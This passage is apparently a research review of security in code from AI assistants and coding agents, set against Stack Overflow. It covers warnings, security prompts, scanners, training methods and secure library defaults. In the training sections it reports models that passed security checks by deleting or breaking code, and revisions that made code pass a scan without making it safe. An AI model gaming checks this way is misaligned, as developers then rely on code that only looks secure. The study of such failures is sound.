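Public projects provide some evidence from real work. In Kraishan's data, project owners merged 83% of the pull requests from OpenAI's Codex, 76% of those from people and 43% of those from Copilot. Owners therefore don't accept everything that agents send. But Kraishan didn't record why they rejected the others, and security may seldom have been the reason.

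Only 5% of Codex's pull requests and 51% of Copilot's had review records. Among those, Copilot's averaged 3.6 reviews by people, while Codex's usually had one or two quick ones. An owner can read a change without leaving a formal review, so pull requests without a record may still have been read. Kraishan had no review records for the human pull requests, so he couldn't test whether people check agents' code more or less carefully than each other's.

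The share of merged changes that developers later undo is a rough sign of what reviewers missed. Within 90 days, developers had apparently undone 6.1% of merged changes from the coding agent Codex, 14.5% of those from another agent, Devin, and 11.5% of those from people. But developers usually undo a change because something has visibly gone wrong, and a security flaw can go unnoticed in working code for years.

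### The missing comparison

Neither these experiments nor the earlier user studies that Mousavi and colleagues compare with their own gave one group only a forum and another only an assistant for the same security tasks. In the experiments by Perry, Sandoval, Jost and Mousavi and their colleagues, people with and without an assistant could use forums, documentation and anything else on the web. The results therefore show what happens when developers add an assistant to their usual sources, not what happens when it replaces Stack Overflow.

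They also can't separate k from r, the insecure share of the code on offer, because a finished program reflects both. Jost and colleagues' three groups wrote about equally secure programs. Gemini's users must therefore have caught a smaller share of the flaws if its suggestions were safer than the code another group found online, and a larger share if they were less safe. Nobody measured how secure the suggestions or the web pages were, so either could be true.

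To measure k, researchers would have to record every piece of insecure code that participants saw, from a forum page or a model, and check how much of it remained in the finished programs. To reliably distinguish a k of 0.80 from one of 0.90, they would need about 200 insecure examples from each source, even if each example went to a different participant.

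## Do warnings and reminders still work when a model supplies the code?

Reminders to consider security often still help when a model writes the code, whether they go to the developer or to the model. Warnings about particular flaws are less reliable, because models seldom give them unprompted and developers sometimes keep the flawed code even after a warning.

Warnings could fail on forums too, as those beneath the empty trust manager did. Researchers therefore tried *nudges*, which change how a website or tool presents choices in order to steer people without forbidding any option.

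### Five nudges on Stack Overflow

Fischer, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Stack Overflow Considered Helpful!*, designed a modified version of the site for Java code that uses encryption or checks certificates. It had five nudges:

- Simplification: the advice appeared on Stack Overflow itself, so developers didn't have to install another tool.
- Warnings: a box around each insecure snippet explained the risk, and a note pointed to the faulty line.
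- Convenience: links below the warning led to similar snippets without known flaws.
- Reminders: when someone copied an insecure snippet, the rest of the page blurred.
- Defaults: search results listed posts with only secure snippets first.

The site needed a classifier to decide which snippets were insecure. For each important call, such as the one that sets an initialization vector (IV), a program drew a dependency graph, as in the 2017 study of Android apps, and kept the instructions within five steps of the call. One insecure pattern was an IV made from fixed text such as "fedcba9876543210".

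A neural network turned each of these small graphs into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar code. To train it, the researchers compiled code from 824 open-source Android apps twice, once as complete programs and once in pieces, because forum snippets have to be compiled that way. The network learned to give both versions of the same code nearly the same list. Two experts then labelled the patterns in 10,558 forum snippets, and the researchers used most of these labels to train the network to separate secure from insecure code.

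On the patterns held back for testing, the network had an average AUC of 0.992, which means it would rate a random insecure pattern as more suspicious than a random secure one about 99% of the time. The word-count classifier from the 2017 study scored between 0.85 and 0.98, depending on the type of call.

The researchers also used the network to check whether the forum contained better code to recommend. Of 6,442 insecure methods, 6,402 (99.4%) had a counterpart that served the same purpose and contained no insecure pattern the network could detect. For about three quarters, the counterpart's code was also very similar. So developers who copied insecure code could usually have found a safer version on the same site.

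### What people copied and what they kept

Fischer and colleagues gave 27 people, mostly students, an hour to complete five Java tasks. They randomly assigned 16 to the modified Stack Overflow, which had warnings, recommendations and reminders, and 11 to the ordinary site. Everyone could search only Stack Overflow posts containing the labelled snippets. The paper doesn't list the altered search order among the features studied, so the experiment probably didn't test it.

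| Task | Secure solutions with nudges | Secure solutions without |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a cipher and its mode | 87% | 82% |
| Create a secret key | 85% | 40% |
| Write a trust manager that accepts one server's certificate | 77% | 33% |
| Create an IV | 46% | lower, but possibly by chance |
| Choose a secure version of TLS | 38% | lower, but possibly by chance |

Across the five tasks combined, the odds of a secure solution were about 3.7 times as high with nudges as without (p < 0.01). The nudges had no significant effect on how many solutions worked.

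The results for individual tasks are less certain than the paper reports. Its percentages imply that 11 of 13 keys were secure with nudges, compared with 4 of 10 without. For trust managers, the implied counts are 10 of 13 with nudges and 3 of 9 without. The paper reports p < 0.001 for both tasks, but the usual chi-square test on these counts gives p-values of about 0.03 for keys and 0.04 for trust managers.

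With or without warnings, people copied about 27 insecure snippets for every 100 secure ones. People who saw no warnings usually pasted what they had copied into their solutions. Those who were warned tended to discard the insecure code and look for something else, and they pasted none of it in the cipher, key and trust manager tasks.

The researchers think the reminder was the most likely reason, because it appeared when someone copied insecure code. Since everyone in the group saw both warnings and reminders, the experiment can't separate their effects. The recommendations had little effect. About 87% of participants remembered seeing them, but the group clicked only 22 links, which led to eight copies and four pastes.

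The weak results for IVs and TLS had different causes. Seven IV solutions were insecure even with nudges. Four reused code that the classifier had wrongly recommended. In the other three, participants combined two snippets that were each correctly marked as safe, taking the line that sets the IV from one and an unrelated empty array from the other. In Java, this produces an IV of all zeros. All eight insecure TLS solutions came from snippets that the site had clearly marked as insecure.

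A one-hour experiment also can't show whether developers would get used to the warnings and start to ignore them.

### Warning a developer about a model's code

Someone who gets code from an assistant doesn't see a warning on Stack Overflow, but their code editor can still warn them because it can check code from any source. Nguyen and colleagues built an early tool of this kind, FixDroid, into Android Studio. It looked for flaws in encryption code and suggested quick fixes.

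Rauf, Petre and colleagues point out in *The Case for Adaptive Security Interventions* that developers still write common vulnerabilities, although many tools could help them avoid doing so. Bappy and colleagues cite research by Johnson and colleagues, who found that developers avoid static analysis because they misread the warnings, can't tell how serious a problem is, or find the tool hard to fit into their work. A quick fix helps with some of this, since the developer doesn't have to work out the repair.

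Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers' Security Behavior*, directly tested warnings about a model's code. They hired 76 freelance developers to write code that stores passwords. Three of the four groups had a ChatGPT-like assistant that the researchers had altered to recommend hashing passwords with MD5, which is insecure. The researchers tried reminders about security, warnings that the suggestion was insecure, and official guidelines on password storage.

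All three made developers more aware of security. Still, 32% of those who were warned that the recommendation was insecure accepted a weak solution. They mistakenly thought it was secure, and many were confident in their choice. As with the TLS snippets on Stack Overflow, a clear label was not enough to prevent this. The 32% doesn't measure how much the warning helped, though, because some of the other 68% would presumably have rejected MD5 without it.

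A reminder before the work begins may do more. In an experiment from before ChatGPT, Naiakshina and colleagues asked 20 students to build a registration page and told only half of them to store the passwords securely. The other half all stored passwords as plain text. Yardim, Serafini and colleagues repeated the task with 21 students in *The AI tool can't make it any worse* (2026), then ran an online version with 80 freelancers. They told some participants to use an AI tool, some to store the password securely and some to do both, and gave the rest neither instruction.

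In the online experiment, developers who received the security instruction still wrote significantly safer code, and also telling them to use AI didn't weaken the effect. Those who received both instructions wrote more secure code than those who used no AI. Without the security instruction, many participants focused on getting the registration page to work.

Password storage is a favourable case. Rashidi's comparison showed that models can usually supply the safe method, so a developer may only have to ask for it. But developers often don't ask, even when they know the risks, as Bappy and colleagues found when they watched professionals work with a coding agent.

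### Does the model warn the user?

An assistant could also point out a flaw without being asked, as people sometimes did in the comments on Stack Overflow. In *Do LLMs Consider Security?*, Sajadi, Le and colleagues gave three models 300 Stack Overflow questions that contained insecure Python or JavaScript code but did not mention security.

In one question, a developer wanted to know why stray characters appeared at the end of web addresses saved to a file. The program fetched the pages like this:

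```python
# Insecure: accepts any certificate
response = requests.get(url, verify=False)

# Safe: checks the certificate, as the library does by default
response = requests.get(url)
```

All three models explained the stray characters, but none mentioned `verify=False`, which does much the same harm as the empty trust manager in an Android app.

For half of the questions, Stack Overflow users had posted an answer or comment pointing out a security problem. For the other half, they hadn't, and the researchers disguised that code by renaming variables and adding lines that do nothing. This made the models less likely to recognize the questions from their training data.

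| Model | Warned when forum users had also warned | Warned when they had not, with disguised code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 60 of 150 (40%) | 25 of 150 (17%) |
| Llama 3 | 42 of 150 (28%) | 19 of 150 (13%) |
| Claude 3 | 33 of 150 (22%) | 18 of 150 (12%) |

The models may have learned some of their warnings from the forum, but the experiment can't establish this because the second set of questions differed from the first in two ways. The code was disguised, and nobody had noticed its flaws. Flaws that people notice may also be easier for a model to find.

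The models warned about exposed secrets more often than about most other problems, in around 30% of cases. They hardly ever mentioned path traversal, a flaw that models also often left in their own code. The models' warnings were usually more informative than those from the forum. On the first set of questions, the models explained the cause of the problem in 91% to 95% of their warnings. Forum users, who often left only a short comment, did so in 82% of theirs.

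These models are old, but the newer coding agents that Sun and colleagues tested also seldom warned about their own code unprompted. They usually found the flaw when asked to review the code.

Even a requested review can miss vulnerabilities. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026) found four types that all three models tested consistently missed. When Claude Opus 4.7 missed a flaw, it often reported no problems, which a developer could easily mistake for evidence that the code was safe.

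The user also has to act on the warning. Sajadi and colleagues examined 102 programming conversations that developers had shared publicly in 2023 and in which either ChatGPT or the user mentioned security. ChatGPT raised the subject first in 69 of them, and the user asked more about it in only 14 of those. Some of the other users may have changed their code without saying so. But many of ChatGPT's remarks were too general to act on, such as advice to keep privacy and security in mind.

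### Reminding the model

A developer can put the reminder into the request instead. For *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, Andročec (2026) wrote descriptions of 100 web applications, from a page that greets visitors by name to systems with several kinds of user. Two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, built each application twice, once with an extra paragraph of security requirements in the request and once without it. The paragraph was the same for every application.

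The paragraph told the agents to follow best practice and listed specific measures, such as parameterized database queries, password hashing with bcrypt or Argon2, and reading secret keys from outside the code. Andročec then ran the same scanners on all 400 applications.

| Measure | Without the paragraph | With the paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Findings per application, Claude Code | 20.2 | 13.2 |
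| Findings per application, Codex | 20.0 | 13.8 |
| High-severity findings in the agents' own code, total | 103 | 54 |
| Packages requested per application, Claude Code | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| Packages requested per application, Codex | 3.0 | 6.5 |
| High-severity advisories about packages, total | 198 | 344 |

The *rate ratio* is the number of findings with the paragraph divided by the number without it. Adjusted for the application's language and complexity, it was 0.65 for Claude Code and 0.69 for Codex, a reduction of about a third for both.

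Most of this improvement came from settings that apply to a whole website, such as the instructions a server sends to browsers and the protections on its cookies. Flaws in these settings are usually less serious than one that lets an attacker read private files. High-severity findings also fell, from 103 to 54, which is more encouraging, although Andročec didn't confirm that an attacker could exploit any of them.

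The paragraph also made the agents install about twice as many packages. Some were unnecessary, because the agents had treated some of the security requirements as features to build. Andročec compared 38 pairs of JavaScript applications whose descriptions mentioned no users or accounts. The agents included a package for logins or sessions in 36 of the 38 applications built with the paragraph, compared with 17 of those built without it.

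Many of the new packages introduced known vulnerabilities. For example, the JavaScript package `bcrypt` does the password hashing that the paragraph called for, but installing it took extra tools with flaws listed in public advisories. Three packages accounted for all the high-severity advisories that came only from packages added because of the paragraph. However, the risk per package didn't rise. The JavaScript applications had 0.49 high-severity advisories per requested package without the paragraph and 0.40 with it.

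An advisory about an installation tool doesn't mean that visitors can attack the finished website. The added danger is therefore probably smaller than the increase from 198 to 344 suggests, but the developer still has to keep each package up to date.

Naming safer packages in the request might avoid much of this. Twelve applications used only alternatives that need no such tools, such as `bcryptjs` instead of `bcrypt`, and had no high-severity package advisories. The 67 applications that used at least one of the other packages averaged 5.1 of these advisories. Andročec noticed this pattern only after looking at the results, and Claude Code had built 11 of the 12 applications, so the pattern needs a separate test.

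Each request with the paragraph was also longer and asked for more work. Andročec had no comparison group with an equally long paragraph on another subject, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from the security advice.

### Why other security prompts did less

Security prompts have had very uneven results. Blain and Noiseux found that explicitly asking for secure code improved results by an average of only 4 percentage points. It had no measurable effect on programs that calculate how much memory to reserve, a calculation in which their solver was good at finding mistakes. They suspect that models have learned to leave out the necessary check because most C code on the internet omits it.

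Naming the weakness to avoid also did little in Zhao and colleagues' tests on existing Python projects. Andročec also cites work by Kharma and colleagues with five models and four programming languages. The prompts in that work changed which types of flaw appeared but didn't significantly reduce the total number.

Andročec's explanation is that the paragraph works best when an agent is choosing the basic settings of a new application. In an existing project, somebody has already made those choices, and the remaining flaws are in the program's logic. This fits Zhao and colleagues' results. In Andročec's own data, the reduction also seemed smaller for the more complex applications (26% to 30%) than for the simpler ones (37% to 41%), but that difference could be due to chance.

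The explanation doesn't fit the C and C++ experiment by Sun and colleagues, in which one sentence about security raised agents' success rates in existing projects. The age of the models may also matter, since newer agents may be better at applying a general instruction to the code they are working on. Blain and Noiseux's tests included older models such as GPT-4o. On the original BaxBench, according to Andročec, a general reminder helped only the models that reason before they answer.

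More specific prompts usually seem to work better. Surikov cites experiments in which guidance about particular weaknesses reduced flaws by as much as 77% in one case and 94.5% in another. But the researchers in those tests knew which weakness each task was likely to produce, and a developer who doesn't know this can't name the weakness in a prompt. Mousavi and colleagues similarly found that Copilot gave better security advice when developers asked clear, specific questions, and they conclude that developers still need to understand security.

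Asking the model to play an expert has had mixed results. Surikov cites a study by Bruni and colleagues in which a prompt giving GPT models a security-conscious role reduced vulnerabilities by up to 56%. Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *WildCode Revisited*, found no consistent benefit. They took 1,126 requests that people had really sent to ChatGPT and gave them to five other models in four versions:

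- the original request;
- the request with an instruction to act as a security researcher;
- the request with a statement that the code had a security issue;
- the request with a scanner's description of the issue.

The scanner's description gave the best results for most of the models. Assigning the role of security researcher sometimes gave worse results than the original request.

But the study's main score can't show which prompt produced the fewest flaws. The researchers gave each finding a weight of 5, 3 or 1 for high, medium or low severity, and then took the average:

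**Score = total weight of the findings ÷ number of findings**

A lower score is supposed to mean safer code, but the score is an average of the flaws' severity, so fixing a minor flaw can raise it. A program with one high-severity flaw and one low-severity flaw scores (5 + 1) / 2 = 3. If the model fixes only the minor flaw, the program becomes safer but its score rises to 5. The study does show that the wording of a prompt affects the kinds of flaw that appear, although the researchers describe the effect as small.

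### Standing instructions

Developers don't have to remember to include the security paragraph every time. Many coding agents read a project instruction file, often named `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, with every task, so a team can write its security rules there once. Some of the developers Bappy and colleagues interviewed had written their own reusable security prompts, without guidance from their employers or tool makers.

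A guide from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, suggests including both general principles and rules for particular languages in such a file (OpenSSF, 2025). One rule for Python is to run commands without the shell, which prevents the command injection that models often introduced in Rashidi's tests. One for Java is to hash passwords with an established class instead of a custom one.

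Few teams seem to use the files this way. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) cites a study of 2,303 agent instruction files, of which 14.8% mentioned security. Another study examined 12,110 rules files for the Cursor editor and found that about 4.4% of the instructions concerned security. Files can also contain harmful instructions. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, telling agents to follow a project's existing style made them more likely to copy its flaws.

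It is hard to say how much a security file helps. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested a one-page file with four agents, but none of them wrote any real bugs of the kind it checked for, with or without the file, so the test could not show a benefit. Andročec's paragraph could go into such a file, but he tested it only as part of a request for a new application. In a long session on an existing project, the agent would also have many other files and instructions to deal with.

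### Scanning the code before anyone accepts it

A scanner can supply the specific warning that a developer doesn't know how to write. Sajadi and colleagues chose 50 of their questions for which none of the three models had warned about the flaw. They gave these to GPT-4 again, first with "Address security vulnerabilities" added at the end, and then with the CodeQL scanner's description of the flaw.

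| Addition to the question | Flaw addressed when forum users had warned | Flaw addressed when they had not |
|---|---|---|
| General reminder | 19 of 25 | 6 of 25 |
| Scanner's description | 24 of 25 | 20 of 25 |

The scanner helped most on the unfamiliar code, where GPT-4 had trouble finding the flaw by itself. But the test favoured scanners. The researchers had used CodeQL to choose the insecure questions, so it always had a finding to report. In 4 of the 50 replies, GPT-4 dealt with the security problem but did not answer the user's question.

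Surikov built this kind of check into an automatic process. A Claude model wrote a short Python program, two scanners checked it, and a second model reviewed it. The first model then revised the program, and the scanners checked it again. In one version of the process, the first model received the reviewer's comments and background information on the weaknesses. In the other, it also received the scanners' findings.

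The average number of findings fell by 42%, from 1.34 to 0.78 per program, with the reviewer's comments alone, and by 57% with the scanners' findings as well. The improvement was smallest for Opus 4.8, whose first drafts had the fewest findings, and largest for Haiku 4.5, whose first drafts had the most. With both kinds of feedback, the scanners found nothing in 65% to 75% of the revised programs, depending on the model.

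The 57% probably overstates the real improvement, because the same scanners produced the advice and checked the result. A model can sometimes make code pass a scan without making it safe, as some repairs in Rashidi's experiment showed.

Repairs can also introduce new flaws. In Surikov's experiment, 15% to 22% of the revisions introduced at least one new type of finding. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) cites similar evidence from Yan and colleagues, who found that tool-guided repairs were inconsistent and sometimes caused new problems. Each revision therefore needs another scan, and tests to confirm that the program still works.

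Old forum discussions can supply the warning too, as they do for the tool in *Inference-Time Safety For Code LLMs Via Retrieval-Augmented Revision*.

These experiments measured what models wrote after a scan, not what developers kept. If the scan and revision happen before the developer sees the code, it makes little difference whether the developer would have read the warning. If the scanner only displays a message in the editor, its effect depends on how the developer responds, as it did with FixDroid.

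### Where to put the reminder

The Stack Overflow reminder lowered k, the share of insecure code that people keep, but didn't change r, the share of offered code that is insecure. Adding a paragraph about security to a request mainly lowers r, as does returning scan results to the model.

The forum reminder also depended on the copy command, which gave the site a good moment to interrupt. A coding agent writes directly into the project's files, so nobody copies anything. A tool could show the reminder when a developer accepts the agent's changes, but by then the flawed line may be one of several hundred. A warning is easier to act on while the agent is still working, and the agent can act on it itself.

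Warnings in an agent's closing message would probably help least. Suppose an agent mentions 11.8% of its flaws, the highest rate Sun and colleagues found, and every developer reads the message. If 68% of developers then reject the code, the same share as among those warned in the experiment by Naiakshina and colleagues, the warnings would remove at most 0.118 × 0.68, or about 8%, of the insecure code that developers would otherwise have kept.

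## Can secure defaults be built into models, libraries and platforms?

Warnings and security prompts help only when a person or a model acts on them. A *secure default*, a setting or behaviour that is safe unless someone deliberately changes it, also protects people who never think about security. Libraries and web frameworks have had such defaults for years, but building them into models has proved harder. Several training methods made code look safer partly because the code no longer worked, and researchers have mostly tested the better recent methods on small models.

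### Changing the order of search results

In *The Effect of Google Search on Software Security* (2021), Fischer and colleagues tested a remedy for insecure forum code that required no effort from developers. Most developers reach Stack Overflow through Google, so the researchers changed which pages came first in the search results.

The researchers first measured how Google normally ordered search results. They emailed developers with public GitHub profiles, and 192 of those developers searched for help with three encryption tasks: choosing a cipher, creating a key and creating an initialization vector (IV). The developers' 274 different queries returned 3,800 results. The researchers labelled a Stack Overflow page insecure if its top answer contained insecure code.

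About 7% of the Google results led to insecure Stack Overflow pages and 3% to secure ones. The rest had no security label, mostly because they led to other sites. Insecure pages made up 55% of the labelled pages on these topics but about 70% of the labelled results, so Google showed them more often than their number alone would explain.

The top three results received 79% of the clicks. To estimate how often an insecure page appeared there, the researchers used the binomial formula, which treats each result as an independent draw:

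**P(k insecure results out of n) = C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ**

Here, p is the insecure share of the results, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n positions. The formula gave a 22.8% chance of an insecure result in the top three, compared with 9.2% for a secure one. The 22.8% is the chance of exactly one insecure result, although the paper describes it as the chance of at least one, which is about 25%.

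The researchers then built a modified search engine with a Google tool that raises or lowers individual pages in the results according to an assigned score between −1 and 1. They gave insecure pages −1. For keys and IVs, they gave 1 to pages that showed the whole safe procedure and 0.1 to other secure pages, because many secure answers show how to encrypt with a key but not how to create one. A reader then has to search again and may find a less secure answer. To find the complete examples, the researchers used a program to group similar snippets, then read one from each group. When they repeated the original queries, insecure pages almost disappeared from the top three results.

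In the second study, 218 developers wrote short Java programs for the same tasks, 100 using the ordinary search engine and 118 using the modified one. Insecure results made up 68.8% of the labelled results from the ordinary engine and 17.3% of those from the modified one.

The developers' code changed much less. With the ordinary engine, they averaged about 1.6 secure solutions out of three, however much they searched. With the modified engine, those who searched less than the median also averaged about 1.6, while those who searched more averaged about 1.9. The modified engine had a significant effect on security only in combination with the number of searches (p < 0.05), with each extra search per task multiplying the odds of a secure solution by about 1.13.

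Participants chose how much to search, so those who searched more may have differed in other ways, such as patience. But people who searched more with the ordinary engine didn't write safer code, as they should have if patience explained the result.

People using the modified engine were also less likely to submit working programs. Nineteen of them had only one working solution, compared with nine in the other group. The researchers attribute this to an uneven split of participants, since those 19 had searched much less than average. Among people who searched more than the median, those using the modified engine had slightly more working solutions.

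Labelling the whole web by hand would be a lot of work, so the researchers also tried a simpler version that lowered insecure pages and ranked the secure ones by their Stack Overflow votes. On a scale where 1 is the ideal order for security, it scored 0.86, compared with 0.89 for the full method and 0.45 for Google. Nearly all of the improvement came from knowing which pages to lower.

### Removing flawed code from the training data

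A model gives every possible next token a probability, and training can change those probabilities. Suppose a model about to write a database query has a 60% chance of using a safe parameterized query and a 40% chance of joining user input into the command. Training that changed those chances to 95% and 5% would give most programmers safe code even if they didn't ask for it or see a warning.

One way to build secure defaults into a model is to remove insecure examples before training. *Bridging Generation and Training*, a 2026 review of quality problems in coding models, found ten papers that linked vulnerable training examples to weaknesses in generated code. Many such links are only correlations, but Improta, Tufano and colleagues ran a controlled comparison in *Quality In, Quality Out* (2025).

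Researchers collected 4.4 million Python functions from public code and scanned them with Semgrep, which flagged about 5% for security or other quality problems. They trained two copies of a small model, DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, one on all the functions and the other on only those with no flags or syntax errors. Each copy then wrote functions from the same 551,641 descriptions.

Semgrep flagged 5.85% of the functions from the first copy and 2.16% of those from the second. Removing the flawed examples had little effect on whether the code worked, as the first copy solved 51% of a separate set of 164 problems and the second solved 50%.

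Most of the improvement was in findings unrelated to security. The paper's totals imply that security findings fell by 45%, from about 5,000 in the first copy's code to 2,800 in the second's, while findings of all kinds fell by 69%. Improta and colleagues used the same scanner, Semgrep, to clean the data and to judge the results, so the second copy's code may still contain flaws that Semgrep can't detect. Both copies had already learned from much more code before the experiment, which may explain some of the remaining findings.

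This is still some of the best evidence that models learn bad practices from public code, because the model copies differed only in their last round of training.

A smaller experiment shows that such a test can reveal little if the model is too weak. Xia and Alalfi (2025), in *Taught by the Flawed*, removed the 6% of about 114,000 Python functions that another scanner, Bandit, had flagged. They gave five requests to models trained with and without those functions. Most of the output was unusable. For a database lookup, the model trained on everything inserted the username directly into the query, while the other used placeholders. But the program with placeholders kept repeating the same condition and wouldn't have run without corrections.

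### Training on a flaw and its repair

Deleting insecure examples from the training data doesn't show a model what to write instead. Other methods train it on pairs of programs, one from before a security fix and one from after.

*Large Language Models for Code* (He and Vechev, 2023) introduced SVEN, an early method of this kind. It leaves the model unchanged and adds a *prefix*, a short series of trained numbers that affects the model's predictions as preceding text would. The researchers trained the prefix on about 1,600 programs from GitHub security fixes. Training made the secure version more probable on the lines that a fix had changed, and kept the model's probabilities on other lines close to their original values.

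On tasks that invite security mistakes, the prefix raised one model's share of secure programs from 59.1% to 92.3%. A second prefix, trained to produce the vulnerable versions, lowered it to 36.8%. With the secure prefix, the model did about as well as before on a separate test of ordinary programming.

*Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* (Wang, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeCoder, a 2024 method that trains the model itself to make secure code more likely and vulnerable code less likely. The training also includes ordinary programming to preserve the model's skill.

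When security and function are measured on different tasks, a model can score well on security by writing programs that don't work. *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* (2024) tested both on the same programs. On one task that checked for cross-site scripting, SVEN's code was secure every time, but only 4% of its programs were both secure and correct, compared with 18% for the original model.

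*A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2025) found the same problem on a larger scale. It tested SVEN, SafeCoder and two other methods on two sets of more than 1,000 tasks. On one set, the methods broke an average of 42% of the programs that had been both secure and working.

For one model, the researchers also read the programs that had changed from working but insecure to apparently secure but broken. SVEN had removed the risky code in 52 of 69 cases and SafeCoder in 12 of 20. With another method, a request to create some files produced only import lines and an empty function, code that would pass any security scan.

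Earlier studies had also relied on CodeQL, a scanner that missed many flaws. CodeQL rated 99% of one set of programs written with SafeCoder as secure, while two other scanners, Bandit and Bearer, rated 75% and 65% as secure. Dai and colleagues manually checked 44 programs written with SVEN and found 21 vulnerable ones, of which CodeQL had caught two.

Wang and colleagues designed a newer method, SecVecCoder, and scored it on programs that were both secure and working. They train one copy of a model to prefer the secure program in each pair and another to prefer the vulnerable one. They then combine the changes that training made to each copy's *weights*, the internal numbers that determine its predictions:

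**New weights = W + (S − W) − θ(V − W)**

W stands for the original model's weights, S for the secure copy's and V for the vulnerable copy's. θ controls how strongly the new model moves away from the vulnerable copy. For example, if a single weight has the invented values W = 0.50, S = 0.56 and V = 0.46, and θ is 1.5, its new value is 0.50 + (0.56 − 0.50) + 1.5 × (0.50 − 0.46) = 0.62.

This works only if the two copies learn different things. With ordinary training, their weights changed in similar directions, presumably because both were mainly learning to write code like the examples. The researchers therefore focused training on the tokens that differ between the two programs, such as the placeholder in a safe query. In most of the six models they tested, the two copies' weights then changed in roughly opposite directions.

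SecVecCoder raised the share of programs that were both secure and working by 2.1 to 36.0 percentage points, depending on the model. It also helped with types of weakness that weren't in the training pairs. But the main test had only 17 tasks, and the models were small, with at most 7 billion weights. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026) likewise found that training on secure code helped with new tasks, but unevenly.

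### Rewarding secure code

In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes programs, an automatic system scores them, and training makes the model more likely to write programs like the high-scoring ones. This doesn't require a correct answer for every task, but the model may find a way to score well that the researchers didn't want, such as deleting all the code.

Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, designed a score that makes deletion unprofitable. Their method, SecCoderX, uses a second model to judge whether each program has a particular weakness. The researchers chose this over ordinary scanners because scanners were too slow and often needed code that compiles. They also found it too expensive to write functional tests for thousands of tasks, so they compared each program with what the original model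 would have written:

**Reward = F + D + L + D × L × (1 + A)**

F is 1 if the answer has the required format. D is 2 if the detector finds no flaw and 0 if it finds one. L is 1 if the program is about as long as the original, −0.5 if it is somewhat too short, and −2 if it is much too short or too long. A measures how similar the two programs' structures are, from 0 to 1.

A secure program about as long as the original, with a similarity of 0.8, scores 1 + 2 + 1 + 3.6 = 7.6. Leaving the insecure original unchanged scores 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 2. An empty answer in the right format also has no flaw, but it scores 1 + 2 − 2 − 4 = −3, assuming a similarity of 0. The model therefore scores higher by leaving the flaw than by deleting the program.

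The researchers compared SecCoderX with SafeCoder and ProSec, which trains a model to prefer repaired code over vulnerable code. These are the average results from two benchmarks for one of the three models they tested, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B:

| Training | Secure programs | Function score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 47.6% | 57.3% | 32.5% |
| ProSec | 48.3% | 37.2% | 20.5% |
| SafeCoder | 43.7% | 40.4% | 20.2% |
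| SecCoderX | 54.0% | 56.3% | 35.8% |

The combined score counts a program's function score only if the program is secure. SecCoderX raised this score by 3.4 percentage points, or about 10%, with very little loss of function. The two older methods lowered the combined score by more than a third.

The detector's mistakes may limit this training. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the detector caught 81% of the vulnerable samples, but 41% of its alarms were false. Similarity to the original program is also an imperfect measure of whether code works. When the researchers removed similarity from the reward, the function score fell by 5.6 points, but the combined score rose slightly because more programs were secure.

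*SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) combined a reward for working code with one based on a security scanner. The scanner reported no problems in the small evaluation, so those results can't show whether the security reward helped.

Neither method based its reward on whether a program withstood a real attack. Automatically written exploits, like those in AutoBaxBuilder, could provide such a reward. The final evaluation would then need different exploits, since a model could learn to write code that resists the attacks used in training but remains open to others.

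A company that runs a model can use any of these training methods, but most of its customers can't. As Andročec points out, SVEN requires access to the model itself, which people who use a hosted agent don't have. Newer commercial models write safer working code in Endor Labs' tests, but the scores don't show how much security training contributed.

### Blocking insecure suggestions

A filter can stop insecure code without retraining the model. In February 2023, GitHub announced a system that blocks insecure patterns in Copilot's suggestions in real time. Ruddigkeit, who works at Microsoft, says it targeted hard-coded passwords and keys, database injection and unsafe file paths, among other common flaws.

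These are sensible targets, but the filter seems to have been far from complete. In Lyu and colleagues' 2026 tests, Copilot still suggested unsafe queries and recently deleted passwords, which the filter either missed or no longer covered.

Missing checks are especially difficult for a filter to detect. When Copilot suggests a line that opens a file, the check on the file's path may be in code that the programmer hasn't written yet. Blocking every such line would make the tool much less useful, but allowing them all would let path traversal vulnerabilities through. An agent's finished change is easier to assess, because the filter can examine the whole program.

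*Constrained decoding* intervenes earlier, while the model is choosing each token. It blocks continuations known to be unsafe or favours those known to be safe. In Dai and colleagues' tests, it was the only one of the four approaches that clearly improved the combined results for some models. But it had an unfair advantage, because the researchers chose its rules after scanning the original model's code for flaws.

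### Libraries that make the choice

A library can take a dangerous decision away from whoever writes the code, whether that is a person or a model. With a traditional encryption library, the programmer has to choose a mode and supply an IV. A simplified library makes both choices:

```python
# The programmer must choose the mode and supply a good IV
cipher = AES.new(key, AES.MODE_CBC, iv)
encrypted = cipher.encrypt(padded_message)

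# The library chooses the mode and creates a new IV each time
encrypted = Fernet(key).encrypt(message)
```

The second version leaves no place for a fixed IV. It also detects tampering.

Acar and colleagues tested libraries of this kind with developers in *Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs* (2017). Simplified libraries can prevent some mistakes, but according to Fischer and colleagues' summary of the results, the developers' code sometimes lacked functions it needed, and the libraries didn't suit several uses. For example, a program that has to read files encrypted by an older system can't use a library that supports only its own format, so the developer has to return to the traditional library and its dangerous choices.

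Models might lose less functionality than people do, since they can often write the right calls for a well-known library, as they did for password hashing in Rashidi's comparison. But a model may not use a new library, or a new safe function in an old library, because it may be missing from the training data or appear there much less often than the older alternative.

A library's developers can avoid this delay by making the existing call safe. Suppose a function called `encrypt` uses a weak mode unless told otherwise. If the developers add `encrypt_safely`, models may go on writing `encrypt` for years, whereas changing what `encrypt` does makes the code that models already write safer as soon as a program installs the new release. However, the change may break older programs or leave them unable to read their own data. A model can also undo the benefit by specifying an old release, as models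 often did in Wang, Wu and colleagues' tests.

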